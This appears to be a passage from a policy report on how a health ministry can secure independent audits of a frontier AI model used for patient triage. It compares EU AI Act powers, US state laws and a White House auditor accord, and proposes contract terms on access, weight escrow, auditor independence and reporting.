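Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the strongest power to inspect. The European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate risks on a European scale, or to judge compliance when the documents it has requested are not enough. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights, but its wording is broad enough for the Commission to ask for them, though a developer would probably contest the request. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

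A ministry cannot order such an evaluation. If it has built the model into its own triage system, it may count as a "downstream provider" and so be able to lodge a complaint, but the Commission decides whether to act.

Hurel and colleagues explain that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, and whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, including to internal components where appropriate. Charnock and colleagues interpret AL1 as the minimum and AL3 as going beyond the current state of the art. The Code suggests that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations. Its evaluators assess large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons, so a biased ranking of patients would probably fall outside their work.

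**American state laws** concentrate on disclosure. By August 2026, three states had enacted laws on developers' safety frameworks, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and report serious safety incidents, but it creates no right to inspect weights. It also defines catastrophic risk so narrowly that unfair triage would not qualify. Both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave enforcement to the state's attorney general.

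The federal government has more influence than its statutes suggest. ARI reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. Without knowing those criteria, a health ministry cannot rely on these interventions.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish, and the published commitments do not specify what the auditors may examine.

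| | Does it reach weights? | Can the ministry invoke it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 92 | Perhaps; it does not name them | No, though it may be able to complain |
| Code of Practice | Some internal access where appropriate; no right to a copy | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | No |
| White House accord | Not specified | No |

Unless its own national law provides more, the only right to inspect that the ministry can enforce itself is one in its contract.

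### Who pays and vets the auditor

An auditor that depends on the developer for its next job has a reason to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. The White House accord appears to leave the hiring to the companies.

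Having the ministry pay only partly removes the conflict of interest, because a ministry that has told parliament its triage system is safe would also like a clean report. It would be better for the developer and the ministry to pay fixed sums to the regulator before the audit. The regulator then chooses the auditor and pays the same fee whatever the result.

Brundage and colleagues suggest several further safeguards. The lead auditor should own no shares in the developer, and staff should wait for a period before moving between the auditor and the developer. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. This limit may be impractical for frontier models because so few people can audit them. For the same reason, recent employees of a developer may have to help with narrow technical tasks, and the auditor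 should disclose the connection if they do.

No established body accredits frontier AI auditors yet. Brundage and colleagues propose one modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Until such a body exists, the regulator has to check auditors' independence and skill. At Banbury, the accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year, while the NCSC reviewed its technical ability separately. A regulator could test an auditor's skill with practice models that contain known backdoors, and should check the auditor's security before giving it access.

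### Model contract terms for the ministry

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments put audit requirements into their purchasing contracts, with the strictest requirements for fields such as health. The periods below are opening positions, and the ministry's lawyers will have to adapt the terms to local law. If the developer rejects escrow, the ministry should keep terms 1, 4, 5 and 8 and have the audits run in an enclave on its own servers.

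1. **Access.** The developer gives named auditors raw text completion, adjustable sampling, token probabilities and unfiltered answers. In the audit enclave it also allows them to analyse and alter activations, compute gradients and fine-tune temporary copies.
2. **Deposit.** Within 30 days of signing, and before each update, the developer deposits the key, the software and the training records with the agreed agent. The ministry supplies the encrypted weights.
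3. **Matching and keys.** No version ranks patients until the agent has confirmed that its decrypted weights match the deposit. Any two of the developer, the agent and the regulator can open the deposit for an audit.
4. **Timing.** The ministry or the regulator may call an audit once a year, whenever the weights change, and after any serious incident. Access begins within ten working days and lasts at least 20, counted from the day the auditor's tools work.
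5. **Choice of tests.** The auditor alone decides what to examine. The developer may object to a program only because it could leak the weights, and must explain how within five working days.
6. **Secrecy.** The developer does not see the test letters or the session logs. The auditor's passwords expire when the audit ends, and the auditor reports any security breach within 24 hours.
7. **Reporting.** The auditor tells the ministry about any danger to patients within 24 hours. The developer has ten working days to correct factual errors in the report but cannot change its conclusions. The ministry may publish the version, the scope, the conclusions and the questions left open.
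8. **Refusal.** If the developer refuses access or misses a deadline without a good reason, the auditor records a failure on the question concerned.
9. **Faults.** After a confirmed fault, the ministry may suspend the model or return to an earlier version at no charge. If the developer has not repaired the fault within 60 days, the ministry may end the contract and recover its fees.
10. **Payment.** Both sides pay their share of the audit to the regulator in advance. Neither may choose, dismiss or reward the auditor.
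11. **Continuity.** These rights bind anyone who buys the developer. If the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws the key, the agent keeps supplying it to the ministry's attested enclave for 12 months, without releasing readable weights, while the ministry finds a replacement. The parties check in advance that this term would survive under the bankruptcy law of the developer's country.
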